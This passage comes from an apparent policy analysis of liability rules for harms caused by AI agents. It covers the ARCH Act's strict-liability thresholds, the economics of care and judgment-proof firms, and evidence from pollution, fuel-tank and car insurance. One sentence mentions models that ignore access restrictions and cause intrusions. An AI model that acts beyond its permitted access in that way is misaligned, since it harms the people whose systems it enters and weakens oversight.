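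Liability would fall on companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that develop, maintain or control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The figure is in brackets in the text, so each state could choose its own. If several such companies contributed to a model, each would be liable to victims for the full loss, and they would then divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm.

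A developer could not defend itself by showing that it was careful, that its model had no defect, or that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but it could still dispute causation. That defence matters most when a criminal misuses a model, which is the danger the institute emphasises. A post from LawAI warns that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation, and that victims may then have a claim only against "small, hostile actors with limited funds". The ARCH Act does not expressly rule out this defence.

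Deployers, integrators, cloud providers and users would be exempt from the Act's strict liability unless a frontier developer controlled them. They would remain liable under other laws, such as negligence law. The Act would void any contract term requiring them to indemnify a developer for its liability under the Act.

The running case falls far below the thresholds. If ten patients were seriously injured in it, the developer's models would have to cause 50 such incidents within a year to reach 500 injuries. That is conceivable for a fault in a widely used model, but the hospital could not easily find out about the other 49. The Act would also create a sharp cut-off, since families would have to prove fault or a defect if 99 people were killed but not if 100 were.

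The thresholds fit poorly with the comparison the institute uses to justify them. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) likens frontier development to blasting and handling toxic chemicals, but a company that blasts rock is strictly liable even if it damages only one house. The high thresholds make better sense as a political compromise that reduces the burden on developers by leaving everyday accidents to existing law.

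The institute's earlier plan would have helped the hospital more. In its response to a Senate roadmap on AI, the Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended strict liability for the most advanced systems and a presumption of negligence for those one tier below. Neither recommendation depended on the size of the harm. Under the presumption, the developer would have had to prove that it was careful, and the developer holds the evidence of how careful it was.

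Other lawmakers have used similar thresholds to limit liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would protect developers from some lawsuits over large-scale harm. The bill's definition of such harm includes the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A careless developer might therefore owe nothing under the Illinois bill for a disaster that would make even a careful developer liable for all the harm under the ARCH Act.

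### Useful activities

Courts have added few activities to the abnormally dangerous list, and they are especially reluctant to add useful ones. Ryan Calo gave Axios this reason for doubting that they would hold AI makers strictly liable. A judge who wrongly imposes strict liability in one lawsuit could burden an entire industry.

Weil's side can reply that strict liability does not ban anything. Blasting is useful too, and builders still do it because the work is worth more than the damage they pay for. LawAI's commentary argues that strict liability would only make developers pay for the harm they cause and the risks they generate. If a model's benefits exceed its harms, its developer should usually be able to pay and still profit.

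That reply is weaker when many of the benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing. Herbosch suggested public subsidies for this situation. Someone would have to estimate those benefits, which a legislature is better placed to do than a judge, so the objection is stronger against courts extending the rule than against a statute.

### Open models

Strict liability could lead companies to stop publishing model weights, because a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them. Researchers and small businesses would then lose models they can inspect and adapt.

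The ARCH Act has a rule for open-weight models that is meant to limit this effect. Developers that release weights would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years of release, including harm from models that others derived from theirs. The Act's general rule is broader, covering all catastrophic harm with no five-year cut-off. It is unclear from the text whether the open-weights rule replaces the general rule or adds to it. If it adds to it, developers would still be liable under the general rule after the five years end.

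A small company could also remove a model's safeguards with far less computing power than the 10²⁶ threshold. This would not make it a frontier developer, so the original developer would be strictly liable for what the altered model did. Victims could still sue the small company for negligence, but it might have little money.

Supporters of the rule can answer that developers should be made to take care before release because they cannot recall a model afterward. The five-year limit also makes some sense, because by then other models may offer the same capabilities and the developer may have made little difference. The objection is strongest for models that are no more dangerous than those already available. The Act covers only models capable of catastrophic harm, but it covers them even if their release made such harm no more likely.

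### Deployers who escape liability

Suppose a power company connects an agent to its grid controls, ignores the developer's instructions to keep a human in charge, and blacks out a city. Under the ARCH Act, victims could recover from the agent's developer without proving fault, while the power company would owe nothing unless somebody sued it under another law. Most victims would choose the easier claim, so the power company would have less reason to be careful, even though it could have prevented the blackout more cheaply than the developer.

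The institute argues that small deployers can seldom test or repair a model, and that developers push liability onto them through contracts. These are good reasons to protect a small broker from an indemnity it had no power to refuse. But the exemption equally protects a large power company that ignored a clear instruction, which these reasons do little to justify.

Developers can put some pressure on customers by charging more for dangerous uses, monitoring what agents do or cutting off careless users, but none of this works once the weights are public. In a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes applying the product liability rules of other industries to AI. Those rules normally require a defect and do not apply to a business that only used the product, so they would put no extra pressure on the power company.

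A simpler remedy would be to keep the victims' strict claim against the developer and let the developer recover a share from any careless deployer. The ARCH Act provides for such claims only between frontier developers, and it is unclear whether a state's general law on contribution would allow them against deployers. In the running case, this right would not delay or reduce the victims' $10 million. If the contractor had ignored warnings, it could lose everything it has to the developer, though that $0.5 million would save the developer little.

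## How does each rule change the care that developers and deployers take?

Economists compare liability rules by working out how much a company would spend on preventing accidents under each. Their standard model assumes that the company knows the risk and chooses whatever costs it least. Real companies know less about the risk and also care about their reputations, but economists can still use the model to find where a rule gives a company too little reason to be careful.

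### Weighing care against accidents

Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. If an accident causes a loss of *L*, the total cost to society is *x* + *p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. The best level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, one more dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected loss.

In the running case, suppose the chance of the $10 million loss is 10% with no spending on care, 5% with $200,000 and 2% with $400,000. Adding the expected loss to the spending on care gives total costs of $1 million, $700,000 and $600,000, so spending $400,000 is the best of the three.

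Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that strict liability and negligence can both lead a company to this level of care. Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and for every accident, so its costs are the same as society's. Under negligence, it pays for an accident only if it took less than *due care*, the level a court requires. If courts set due care at $400,000, a company that spends that much owes nothing for accidents. If it spent only $200,000 on care, it would pay $700,000 in total on average, because it would also be liable for accidents.

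This result depends on courts knowing the right level of care. Suppose they set due care at $200,000 because that is what other developers spend. Every developer will then spend $200,000, the chance of an accident will be 5% instead of 2%, and victims will bear all of the loss. If courts demanded $700,000 of care, a developer would do better to spend $400,000, be found negligent and pay for its accidents. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only the size of the loss.

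Courts can also be unpredictable. Shavell shows that a company unsure how a court will judge it may spend more than the ideal amount on precautions, because the extra spending costs less than risking a large award. This could easily happen in the first years of AI litigation, when nobody knows what courts will expect of a developer.

### How much a company does

Even with $400,000 of care, there is a 2% chance of an accident, and so an expected loss of $200,000. Under strict liability the developer pays for this remaining risk, but under negligence the victims do. The difference affects whether the developer offers the agent at all.

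Suppose a new agent would earn its developer $500,000 before the costs of care and accidents. Under negligence, the developer spends $400,000 on care, keeps $100,000 and goes ahead. But the agent is also expected to cause $200,000 in losses, which brings its total cost to society to $600,000, more than it earns. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $100,000, so it would drop the project or wait until it could make the agent safer.

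Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, calls this the *level of activity*, as opposed to the level of care. His example is taxi drivers, who will hit some pedestrians however carefully they drive. Under negligence, careful drivers do not pay for those accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the accidents and people take fewer rides. Similarly, if 10,000 customers used the agent, negligence would add $40 to each customer's price and strict liability would add $60.

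Courts could in theory treat how much someone does an activity as part of due care, but they would then have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. For an AI developer, they would have to decide how many businesses should be using its agent, or whether the developer should have waited another six months before releasing it. Weil made a similar point about delaying the release of frontier models.

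The argument applies to any precaution that courts leave out when they judge negligence. One of Shavell's examples is a firm's research into safer technology. A developer might prevent more intrusions by studying why models ignore access restrictions than by adding another test before release. If courts look only at the tests, negligence gives the developer little reason to pay for that research. Under strict liability, the developer has reason to pay for it if it reduces the damages the developer expects to owe by more than it costs.

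Liability rules also affect how victims behave. If the haulier knew that somebody else would always pay, it would have less reason to secure its booking system. The law can deal with this by refusing compensation to careless victims, but victims who take due care still have no reason to do less of whatever exposes them to harm. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the loss and on each side's care can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss.

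The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Shavell thinks this helps explain why the law imposes strict liability for wild animals and unusually dangerous activities, which put people at risk while they go about their ordinary lives. The hospital is like those people, since nobody wants it to order fewer medicines.

### When two companies can prevent the same accident

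The analysis changes if both the developer and the deployer can reduce the risk. Suppose a large retailer that can pay any sum replaces the broker as the deployer. The developer can train its model to ask before it cancels a booking, and the retailer can have its staff review cancellations. For simplicity, assume the earlier figures describe each company's choice when the other's precautions stay the same.

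If both companies are strictly liable and each pays half, each bears only $5 million of the loss. A company that spends $400,000 on care has an expected cost of $500,000 (the care plus 2% of $5 million). If it spends $200,000, its expected cost is $450,000 (the care plus 5% of $5 million), so both companies choose the lower amount. The extra $200,000 of care cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points, which saves money only for a company that would bear more than about $6.7 million of the loss, and a $10 million loss cannot be divided so that both companies bear that much.

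A negligence rule can give both the developer and the retailer enough reason to take due care. Each knows that if it is careless and the other is not, it alone will pay the whole $10 million. Shavell credits this result to William Landes and Richard Posner. Negligence therefore has an advantage over strict liability when several companies control the risk, as they usually do with AI agents, though it requires courts to set the right standard of care for each company.

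The two companies could also solve the problem by contract. Under strict liability, they bear the whole loss between them, so both gain if they agree on who will take which precautions. As with indemnities, this works only if they negotiate.

Making one company pay for all the harm avoids dividing the loss but gives the other company no reason to take care. Calabresi's advice to find the cheapest cost avoider does not solve this problem because, as Shavell points out, it assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. If the safest arrangement needs both better training and human review, the law has to give both companies a reason to act.

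### Companies that cannot pay

So far we have assumed that the companies can pay whatever they owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examines what happens when they cannot. A company whose assets, *A*, are less than *L* can lose only *A*, so under strict liability it minimises *x* + *p(x)A* instead of *x* + *p(x)L*. The table applies this to the running case. In every row, the company is the only one liable and has the same three choices of care. Due care under negligence is $400,000.

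| Company | Can pay | Its cost with no care | With $200,000 of care | With $400,000 of care | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Any sum | $1 million | $700,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Integrator | $5 million | $500,000 | $450,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Deployer (the broker) | $1 million | $100,000 | $250,000 | $420,000 | None | None |
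| Operator (the contractor) | $0.5 million | $50,000 | $225,000 | $410,000 | None | None |

The three cost columns assume strict liability. Under negligence, a company that spends $400,000 on care owes no damages. The integrator therefore spends that amount, because its expected cost would be $450,000 with $200,000 of care and $500,000 with none. Under strict liability, raising its spending from $200,000 to $400,000 would reduce its expected damages by only $150,000.

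Shavell proves the general result that negligence can bring about full care from companies that would take less under strict liability. On these figures, a company takes full care under negligence if it has more than $4 million. Under strict liability it needs about $6.7 million. (A company that spends money on care also has less left to lose in an accident, but allowing for this does not change any of the choices in the table.)

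In the integrator's case, negligence also leaves less of the expected loss unpaid than strict liability does. Under strict liability, there is a 5% chance of a $10 million accident and the integrator can pay half of the loss, so the expected unpaid loss is $250,000. Under negligence, the victims get nothing, but the chance of an accident is only 2%, so the expected unpaid loss is $200,000. This result depends on courts setting due care correctly and on victims being able to prove carelessness. Victims of an accident that does happen are still worse off under negligence, because they would have collected $5 million under strict liability.

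Neither rule makes the broker or the contractor careful. Without care, the broker expects to lose only $100,000 from accidents that cost other people $1 million on average. It would therefore run an agent that earned it $150,000, even though the agent does far more harm than good. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. Such companies have little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay.

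A law could require companies to have a minimum level of assets before they run certain agents. Shavell objects that this would exclude businesses that could afford the harm they cause on average but not the harm from a single accident. The broker, for example, could spend $400,000 on care and still afford the remaining $200,000 of expected loss. He also considers a charge equal to the expected harm. If the state charged the broker $1 million for running the agent without care but only $200,000 for running it with full care, the broker would have the right incentive even though it could never pay $10 million. But the state would need to know the risk, and nobody has good accident statistics for AI agents yet.

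A rich company can take as little care as a poor one if it often escapes liability. Suppose victims identify the developer and win only one time in four. The developer then expects to pay $2.5 million for a $10 million accident, so it takes no care under either rule. Strict liability helps if victims lose because they cannot prove fault, but not if they cannot tell whose agent did the damage. Shavell proposes multiplying the damages by the number of accidents per successful claim. In this example, the award would be $40 million, which only a rich company could pay.

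### When making the principal pay improves care

When a company cannot pay for the harm it causes, the usual response is to make a richer company liable for that harm. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) compares a rule that holds only the party that did the harm liable with one that also holds the principal it works for liable. The analysis covers independent contractors as well as employees, though under current law a business is not normally liable for harm done by its contractors, as the *Barclays* case illustrates.

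Sykes begins with a case in which the liability rule makes little difference. If the contractor could pay any award, and contracts cost almost nothing to write and enforce, the two firms could share the risk however they liked. For example, if the law made the principal pay, the contractor could promise to reimburse the principal.

That stops working if the contractor is poor. Suppose the large retailer hires the contractor from the running case to supervise its agent, and only the contractor is liable. The contractor takes no care and can pay just $0.5 million of a $10 million loss. With a 10% chance of an accident, the two firms together avoid $950,000 of expected damages. They can share this saving through a lower fee, which gives the retailer a financial reason to hire a contractor who cannot pay for the full loss.

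If the retailer is also liable, it has good reason to want the contractor to spend $400,000 on precautions. Whether the contractor does so depends on what the retailer can observe. If the retailer can cheaply check the contractor's work, it can specify the precautions and refuse to pay if the contractor omits them.

If the retailer can see only whether an accident happens, it has to reward good results or penalise bad ones. A large penalty won't deter a contractor that has only $0.5 million to lose. On the figures above, the contractor would choose full care only if it stood to lose about $6.7 million from an accident, so the retailer would have to promise it a bonus of more than $6 million for avoiding one. Sykes notes that rewards large enough to work may far exceed the value of the services.

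A deployer should often find it fairly easy to check how well a contractor supervises its AI agent. The agent's log can record each alert and how long the contractor took to respond, and the deployer can insist on seeing it. The deployer would find it much harder to judge how carefully a developer had trained its model. Vicarious liability is therefore a promising rule for deployers that hire contractors to run their agents, as long as the deployer can pay damages.

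Making the broker liable for the contractor would not make either firm more careful. Together they would have $1.5 million at stake, well below the $4 million needed to make any care worthwhile. It would, however, let victims collect another $1 million.

Shavell describes other ways a liable principal can reduce risk. It can buy safer equipment, as an employer might buy a double-walled tanker to transport toxic waste. It can also act as a gatekeeper, like a lender that refuses to finance a dangerous business. A developer that hosts its model could do both, by adding safeguards and refusing customers that won't use them.

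Extending liability also has costs, because victims would sue more parties and companies would spend money investigating everyone they dealt with. Shavell thinks it would not be worthwhile to make a homeowner liable for an accident caused by a truck making a delivery to the house, because the homeowner can do so little to prevent it.

### Making the developer pay what the user cannot

Vicarious liability is a poor fit for the developer and the broker because a customer does not usually work for its supplier. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study a closer case, in which users of a product, such as a gun, injure other people.

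Hay and Spier find that making users alone liable is best if users can pay for all the harm they cause. If users cannot, Hay and Spier find that this rule leads to too little care by users, too few safety features and too much use of the product. The best rule for users who all have similarly limited assets is *residual manufacturer liability*, under which the user pays first and the manufacturer pays the shortfall.

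If the developer counted as the manufacturer, the broker would pay $1 million and the developer $9 million. The victims would be fully compensated, and the broker would still risk losing all its own money, which it would not if only the developer were liable.

The threat of losing $1 million is not enough to make the broker careful, but the developer now has a reason to intervene. Full care would reduce the developer's expected payment from $900,000 to $180,000, so it could pay the broker's $400,000 cost of care and still save $320,000. It could also build the safeguard into its model, or sell only to customers who agree to use one. If the developer raised its prices to cover its remaining liability, the broker would pay for more of the harm its agent might cause, and would use the agent only if it was worth the higher price.

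The outcome is worse if customers differ. Suppose half the developer's customers are brokers like the one in the running case, and the other half can pay for any harm they cause. With full care, the developer expects to pay $180,000 for each broker and nothing for the others. If it charges everyone the same, each customer pays an extra $90,000, so the richer customers subsidise the poorer ones. Hay and Spier find that residual liability can also lead manufacturers to add too many safety features when users differ in wealth.

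The number of products sold can also be wrong if the customers who value the product most are unusually dangerous or unusually safe. A single price includes the average risk, so it is too low for dangerous customers and too high for safe ones. In both situations, Hay and Spier conclude that making only the user liable may be better.

These problems should be smaller for a developer that hosts its model than for a gun maker, because the developer can charge more for risky permissions and offer a discount to customers that prove they can pay. A developer that has published its model's weights is more like the gun maker.

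Residual liability also works only if the manufacturer can pay. If the law assigned this liability to the integrator instead of the developer, the victims would collect $6 million and the other $4 million would go unpaid.

### What companies did when liability changed

No comparable data exist on AI agents. The closest evidence comes from industries that handle dangerous chemicals, where companies have had decades to respond to liability.

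Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined whether companies avoid damages by handing dangerous work to smaller firms, focusing on hazards that cause disease long after exposure. A large manufacturer that kept such work in-house would still be there to sue when its workers became ill. A small firm that took over the work might have closed by then, and if it were still open, it would have little money to pay damages.

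Changes to liability rules in the early 1970s made it more attractive for companies to spin off dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins link these changes to substantial differences in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that such spin-offs may be a significant problem. The evidence is indirect, because a new small firm may not have been set up to avoid damages. Higher liability can also change costs and prices enough to attract small competitors that could pay every claim against them.

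Evidence on pollution is more mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* studied the effects of strict liability for polluters, using differences in the law among American states and over time. The paper found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of accidental releases once the analysis accounted for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted such laws. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

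Only part of Ringleb and Wiggins's explanation applies to AI agents. People usually notice a deleted database or a cancelled delivery within hours or days, so a company cannot count on closing before anyone notices the harm. But the size of the possible damages still gives it the same reason to hand the work to another firm, and doing so may be easier because a firm that runs agents can rent almost everything it uses, whereas a factory needs land and machinery. A large retailer could hire a contractor with $0.5 million in assets to run its agents without moving any equipment.

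*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides stronger evidence that liability changes how much care companies take. It uses the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), about when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. Some federal appeals courts had made parents liable more readily than others. The Supreme Court rejected the stricter courts' approach, so parents in those parts of the country gained protection.

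Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries affected by the change with others, before and after the ruling. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes national trends that affected both groups. Toxic emissions by the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others. The affected subsidiaries spent less on reducing pollution, and Akey and Appel found no evidence that they produced more or moved production between plants. The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model would predict, because the parent's money had mattered most for them.

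A more recent study of chemical companies is consistent with this finding. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each additional layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. But companies with dirtier businesses may create more layers, so this correlation is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the smaller figure from *Bestfoods*.

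Akey and Appel's result applies best to a company that puts its AI agents in a thinly funded subsidiary. If the parent were not liable, it would have less reason to pay for testing and supervision. Making it liable should restore some of that incentive, because a parent can direct and fund its subsidiary.

The size of the effect is less likely to transfer to AI agents. In the running case, a company with $1 million takes no care at all and is five times as likely to have an accident as a company that can pay in full. The 5% to 9% increase in emissions is far smaller, which may be partly because it is an average that includes subsidiaries able to pay for their own clean-ups. American factories also have to comply with pollution rules, so liability is not their only reason to limit emissions. A small firm that runs AI agents may face no comparable regulation, so its care could depend more on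 what it stands to lose in court.

The result also applies poorly to an independent firm like the broker, which has no parent company. The developer is the only company in the running case with enough money to take a parent's place, but it does not own the broker and can influence it only through the product, the price and the terms of access.

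## Does compulsory insurance make insured firms more careful?

An insurer could also provide the money that the broker lacks. A law could require the broker to have liability insurance in order to run its agent, and the insurer would then pay at least part of what the broker owed.

Compulsory insurance can make firms more careful if careless firms pay higher premiums. If every firm pays the same premium, an insured firm has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. Economists call this tendency to take less care once an insurer bears the loss *moral hazard*.

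### What the insurer can see

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the effect of compulsory insurance on firms' care depends largely on whether the insurer can observe that care. In his model, premiums equal expected claims, with nothing added for overheads or profit.

Suppose the broker, with its $1 million and the same three choices of care as before, is strictly liable for the $10 million loss. The law requires $5 million of cover, and the insurer can see how much care the broker takes. The premium is $500,000 if the broker takes no care, $250,000 if it spends $200,000 on care and $100,000 if it spends $400,000. Because the loss is larger than the policy, the broker also risks the money it has left after paying the premium. If it spends $200,000 on care, it has a 5% chance of losing the remaining $750,000, which costs it $37,500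 on average. Care, premium and this average loss add up to $487,500, the lowest total of the three choices.

| Required cover | Premium | Broker's cost with no care | With $200,000 of care | With $400,000 of care | Care it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $100,000 | $250,000 | $420,000 | None |
| $5 million | Priced to care | $550,000 | $487,500 | $518,000 | $200,000 |
| $5 million | Flat | $550,000 | $725,000 | $910,000 | None |
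| $10 million | Priced to care | $1 million | $700,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |

If the broker has $10 million of cover and its premium depends on how much care it takes, it faces the same costs as a developer that can pay any sum, so it makes the same choice.

If the insurer cannot observe how careful the broker is, it has to charge the same premium regardless of care. The insurer expects the broker to take no care, so it charges $500,000 for $5 million of cover. Spending on care would not reduce that premium, so the broker spends nothing. Paying the premium also halves what the broker has left to lose, an effect that Shavell distinguishes from ordinary moral hazard.

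A flat premium cannot make the broker more careless, because it was already taking no care. The danger is greater with firms that have enough money to worry about accidents. Under strict liability, the uninsured integrator spends $200,000 on care because it has $5 million to lose. If it had to buy $10 million of cover at a flat premium, an accident would cost it nothing beyond the premium, so it would stop spending on care and the chance of an accident would double from 5% to 10%.

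Even a flat premium discourages firms from running agents that do more harm than good. With the flat $5 million policy, the broker's agent would cost $550,000 to run, so the broker would no longer run one that earned it only $150,000.

Shavell also compares compulsory insurance with a minimum asset requirement. If insurers can observe care, the best insurance rule is better than the best asset rule, because insurance lets some poorer firms operate and makes them more careful. If insurers cannot observe care, either rule may be better. A $5 million asset minimum would exclude the broker and the contractor, but the integrator would still spend $200,000 on care. A flat $10 million policy would admit any firm that could pay the $1 million premium, but would give none a financial reason to take care.

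The case for excluding poor firms is stronger if care makes accidents smaller instead of less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, show that completely banning people who could not pay for the harm may then be the best rule. A cap on how many bookings an agent can cancel is this kind of precaution. If the cap cut the loss from $10 million to $5 million, the uninsured broker would gain nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it.

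Lawmakers probably require insurance mainly so that victims get paid. Shavell thinks better incentives may be a stronger justification, because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver compensation. He cites an estimate that American victims received 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks provide some of the best evidence that insurance can make firms more careful. Most American tanks installed before 1990 were bare steel, which rusts and leaks. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners, many of them small gas stations, to show they could pay for clean-ups and damage to other people. They needed at least $1 million of cover per leak, from a private insurer or a state fund.

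Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every tank owner the same small fee, whatever the condition of the tanks. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there needed private insurance.

Private insurers charged much more for risky tanks. A 2009 version of Yin, Kunreuther and White's *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* gives one insurer's prices for 2004. A new double-walled tank cost $185 a year to insure, while a single-walled tank more than 35 years old cost $1,850. Owners could get 10% off for better leak detection and another 10% for extra protection against rust. A previous leak raised the price by 10% to 20%. At a station with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year early saved about $3,300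 in premiums.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, excluding 1995, the year of the change.

| State | Annual leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Annual leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

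Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal technical standards forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But they fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

About half of the difference between Michigan and Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout, and the other half came from sites that eventually closed. The Michigan sites that stayed open removed 16% of their tanks. Similar proportions of sites closed in all three states, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak.

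The study has some weaknesses. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Installation dates were missing for 53% of tanks in Illinois, although this did not affect the leak count. Privately insured owners might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, but Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because inspectors tested sites and the penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day. They called for similar studies of the nine other states that later closed their funds.

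The comparison is also between two kinds of cover, so it shows that risk-based premiums work better than a flat fee, but not that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. A theoretical paper addresses that question more directly. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that insurance can produce the right level of care even where fines fail because small firms go bankrupt instead of paying them.

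### Oil wells in Texas

Texas provides evidence on companies that previously had no cover. Oil and gas companies have to plug wells that stop producing, so that the wells don't pollute groundwater. A small company could avoid the cost by going bankrupt. From 2001, Texas required every producer to deposit money or buy a *surety bond*, an insurer's promise to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the company fails and leaves environmental costs behind. Insurers charge more for a bond if a company has weak finances or a poor safety record.

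In *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), the economist Judson Boomhower studied the change. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and renewal dates depended on when the company had first applied. So he could compare otherwise similar companies that came under the rule in different months.

About 6% of producers left the industry immediately, a rate almost 70% above normal. Most of them were small, and they were more likely than those that stayed to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that remained, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Fewer producers left wells unplugged, and blowouts and violations of water-protection rules also fell.

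Boomhower's later article *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) reports that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that water violations fell noticeably among small drillers in the two years after the rule and hardly changed among large ones. Shavell's theory predicts this pattern, because large companies already had enough assets at risk to be careful.

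The renewal dates provide stronger evidence about which companies left than about how the others behaved. Part of the environmental improvement came from the worst performers leaving, which could have happened even if insurers had been unable to observe safety precautions. Also, with a bond, unlike ordinary liability insurance, the insurer can usually reclaim what it pays out from the company, so a company that survives still bears the cost.

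More recent research describes how companies can avoid such costs by selling old wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, covers hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states between 1992 and 2023, according to the NBER summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Among wells that no longer produced, those that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. Wells that went to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged.

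These buyers may differ from other companies in ways the comparison does not capture. But the result suggests compulsory cover needs to be large enough for the riskiest firms. Otherwise a large retailer could still save money by having a thinly insured contractor run its agents.

### Drivers with less to lose

Car insurance has given less encouraging results. Most American states made it compulsory between 1970 and the late 1990s. Insurers could raise a driver's premium after a crash, but they could not yet monitor everyday driving.

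Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. People may buy more insurance where the roads are dangerous, so simply comparing insurance and deaths could mislead. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used a method called *instrumental variables* to look only at changes in the number of insured drivers that resulted from the new laws.

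According to the 2003 version of Cohen and Dehejia's paper, compulsory insurance cut the proportion of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each one-point drop led to about 2% more traffic deaths. Cohen and Dehejia conclude that people drove less carefully once they had insurance. They also estimate that *no-fault* laws, which limit drivers' liability to one another, increased deaths by about 6%.

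The 2% figure is uncertain because it depends on the new laws having increased deaths. When Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' overall effect on deaths directly, they found a slightly negative effect in one analysis and a slightly positive one in another, and neither was statistically significant. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured may have driven more carefully because they were now breaking the law. An earlier study they cite, by Derrig and colleagues, also found no significant effect on death rates.

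A later study, *On the Road Again*, supports their conclusion about moral hazard. It used data from American states between 1982 and 2006 and found that states that raised the compulsory minimum tended to have more traffic deaths. The association remained after allowing for other differences, but it may not be causal, because states may have raised their minimums for reasons related to road safety.

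If insurance does make drivers less careful, it could have a stronger effect in other industries. A careless driver risks injury as well as a lawsuit, and insurance does not remove the fear of injury. The broker's managers face no physical danger from their scheduling agent, so their main reasons to be careful are money and reputation.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

Insurers have several ways to make their customers more careful:

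- **Deductibles:** the customer pays the first part of each loss.
- **Experience rating:** the premium rises after a claim.
- **Inspections:** the insurer checks the customer's precautions before or during the policy.
- **Conditions of cover:** the customer must take certain precautions or disclose certain facts, or it may lose its cover.

Deductibles work poorly for the firms that compulsory insurance is meant to reach. On the figures used here, a firm with a flat premium would spend $200,000 on care only if its deductible exceeded $4 million. The integrator could afford that deductible, but the broker could not. If the broker failed to pay its share, the victims or the insurer would bear the shortfall.

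Safety conditions in an insurance policy can make firms more careful but leave victims uncompensated. If the insurer can refuse to pay because the broker ignored a condition, the broker has more reason to follow it, but the hospital may go unpaid. Some car insurance laws solve this by making the insurer pay the victim and then letting it recover the money from a driver who broke the rules. The same approach would protect the victims of a firm with little money, but it would do little to deter that firm, because the insurer could recover hardly anything from it.

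Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers regulate the firms they insure. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can do some of a government regulator's work, and may do it better, because they have information about many accidents and lose money if they misjudge a risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers are usually much weaker regulators than this theory suggests.

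There are good economic reasons to doubt that compulsory insurance makes firms more careful. An insurer can profit from dangerous customers as long as it charges them enough, so it doesn't need to make them safer. If it pays for research into better precautions, its competitors can copy the results. It also has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. An insurer that has sold a firm $5 million of cover loses the same amount whether the victims lose $5 million or $10 million.

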